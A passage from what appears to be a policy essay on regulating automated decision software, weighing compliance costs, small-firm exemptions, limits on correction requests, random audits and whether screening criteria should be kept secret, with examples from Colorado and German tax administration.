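One AFSA member company estimated internally that compliance in a single area of employment decisions, with 10 to 15 decisions a year, would cost over $200,000 and take four to six months. That is at least $13,000 per decision in the first year. Much of the cost is for setting up the system, but spread over ten years it would still be over $1,300 per decision.

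With so few decisions, the company could have a person make them without the tool and avoid the duties. That works for 15 decisions, but not for a small landlord or shop that depends on purchased software. Exempting small firms would create another threshold to game, since a large company could run its tools through small subsidiaries. Colorado instead makes the deployer's size one factor in what is commercially reasonable. Regulators could also supply standard forms and shared reviewers, which would reduce the fixed cost without exempting anyone.

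The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also worried that a person could keep a decision on hold indefinitely by sending repeated correction requests, each with new documents. Limiting each decision to one review, unless the person has new evidence that they couldn't have sent earlier, would prevent most of this. Random audits don't have this problem, because the regulator sets their size in advance, regardless of how many people complain. For example, checking 2% of 50,000 loan decisions for 15 minutes each takes 250 hours.

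### Does the rule have to be secret?

In Germany, tax authorities must not publish details of the risk system if this could jeopardise the uniform and lawful collection of taxes. If taxpayers knew that the software ignored deductions below a certain amount, many would claim just under it. AFSA similarly warns that publishing exact score cut-offs for credit invites gaming and helps people reverse-engineer the model.

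Secrecy prevents people from checking the rules that apply to them. Lutter and Kreth (2015), writing for German judges' associations, objected that secret instructions and screening systems moved too much power from the legislature to the executive. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, told the Bundestag in 2016 that tax offices must still be able to function if the criteria leak, and concluded that as little as possible should be secret.

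Secrecy does much less good for review triggers, because the party most likely to game them is the deployer, which already knows the threshold. Applicants may sometimes try to influence a score, though, and the Colorado Act allows deployers to withhold information that would compromise fraud prevention programmes required by law.

Random selection needs hardly any secrecy. Even if everyone knows that Rhineland-Palatinate checks 2% of returns, taxpayers can't tell whether theirs will be checked. A regulator could publish the audit rate and the selection method, and later the results. It would only need to keep the selected case numbers secret until the deployer has handed over its list.
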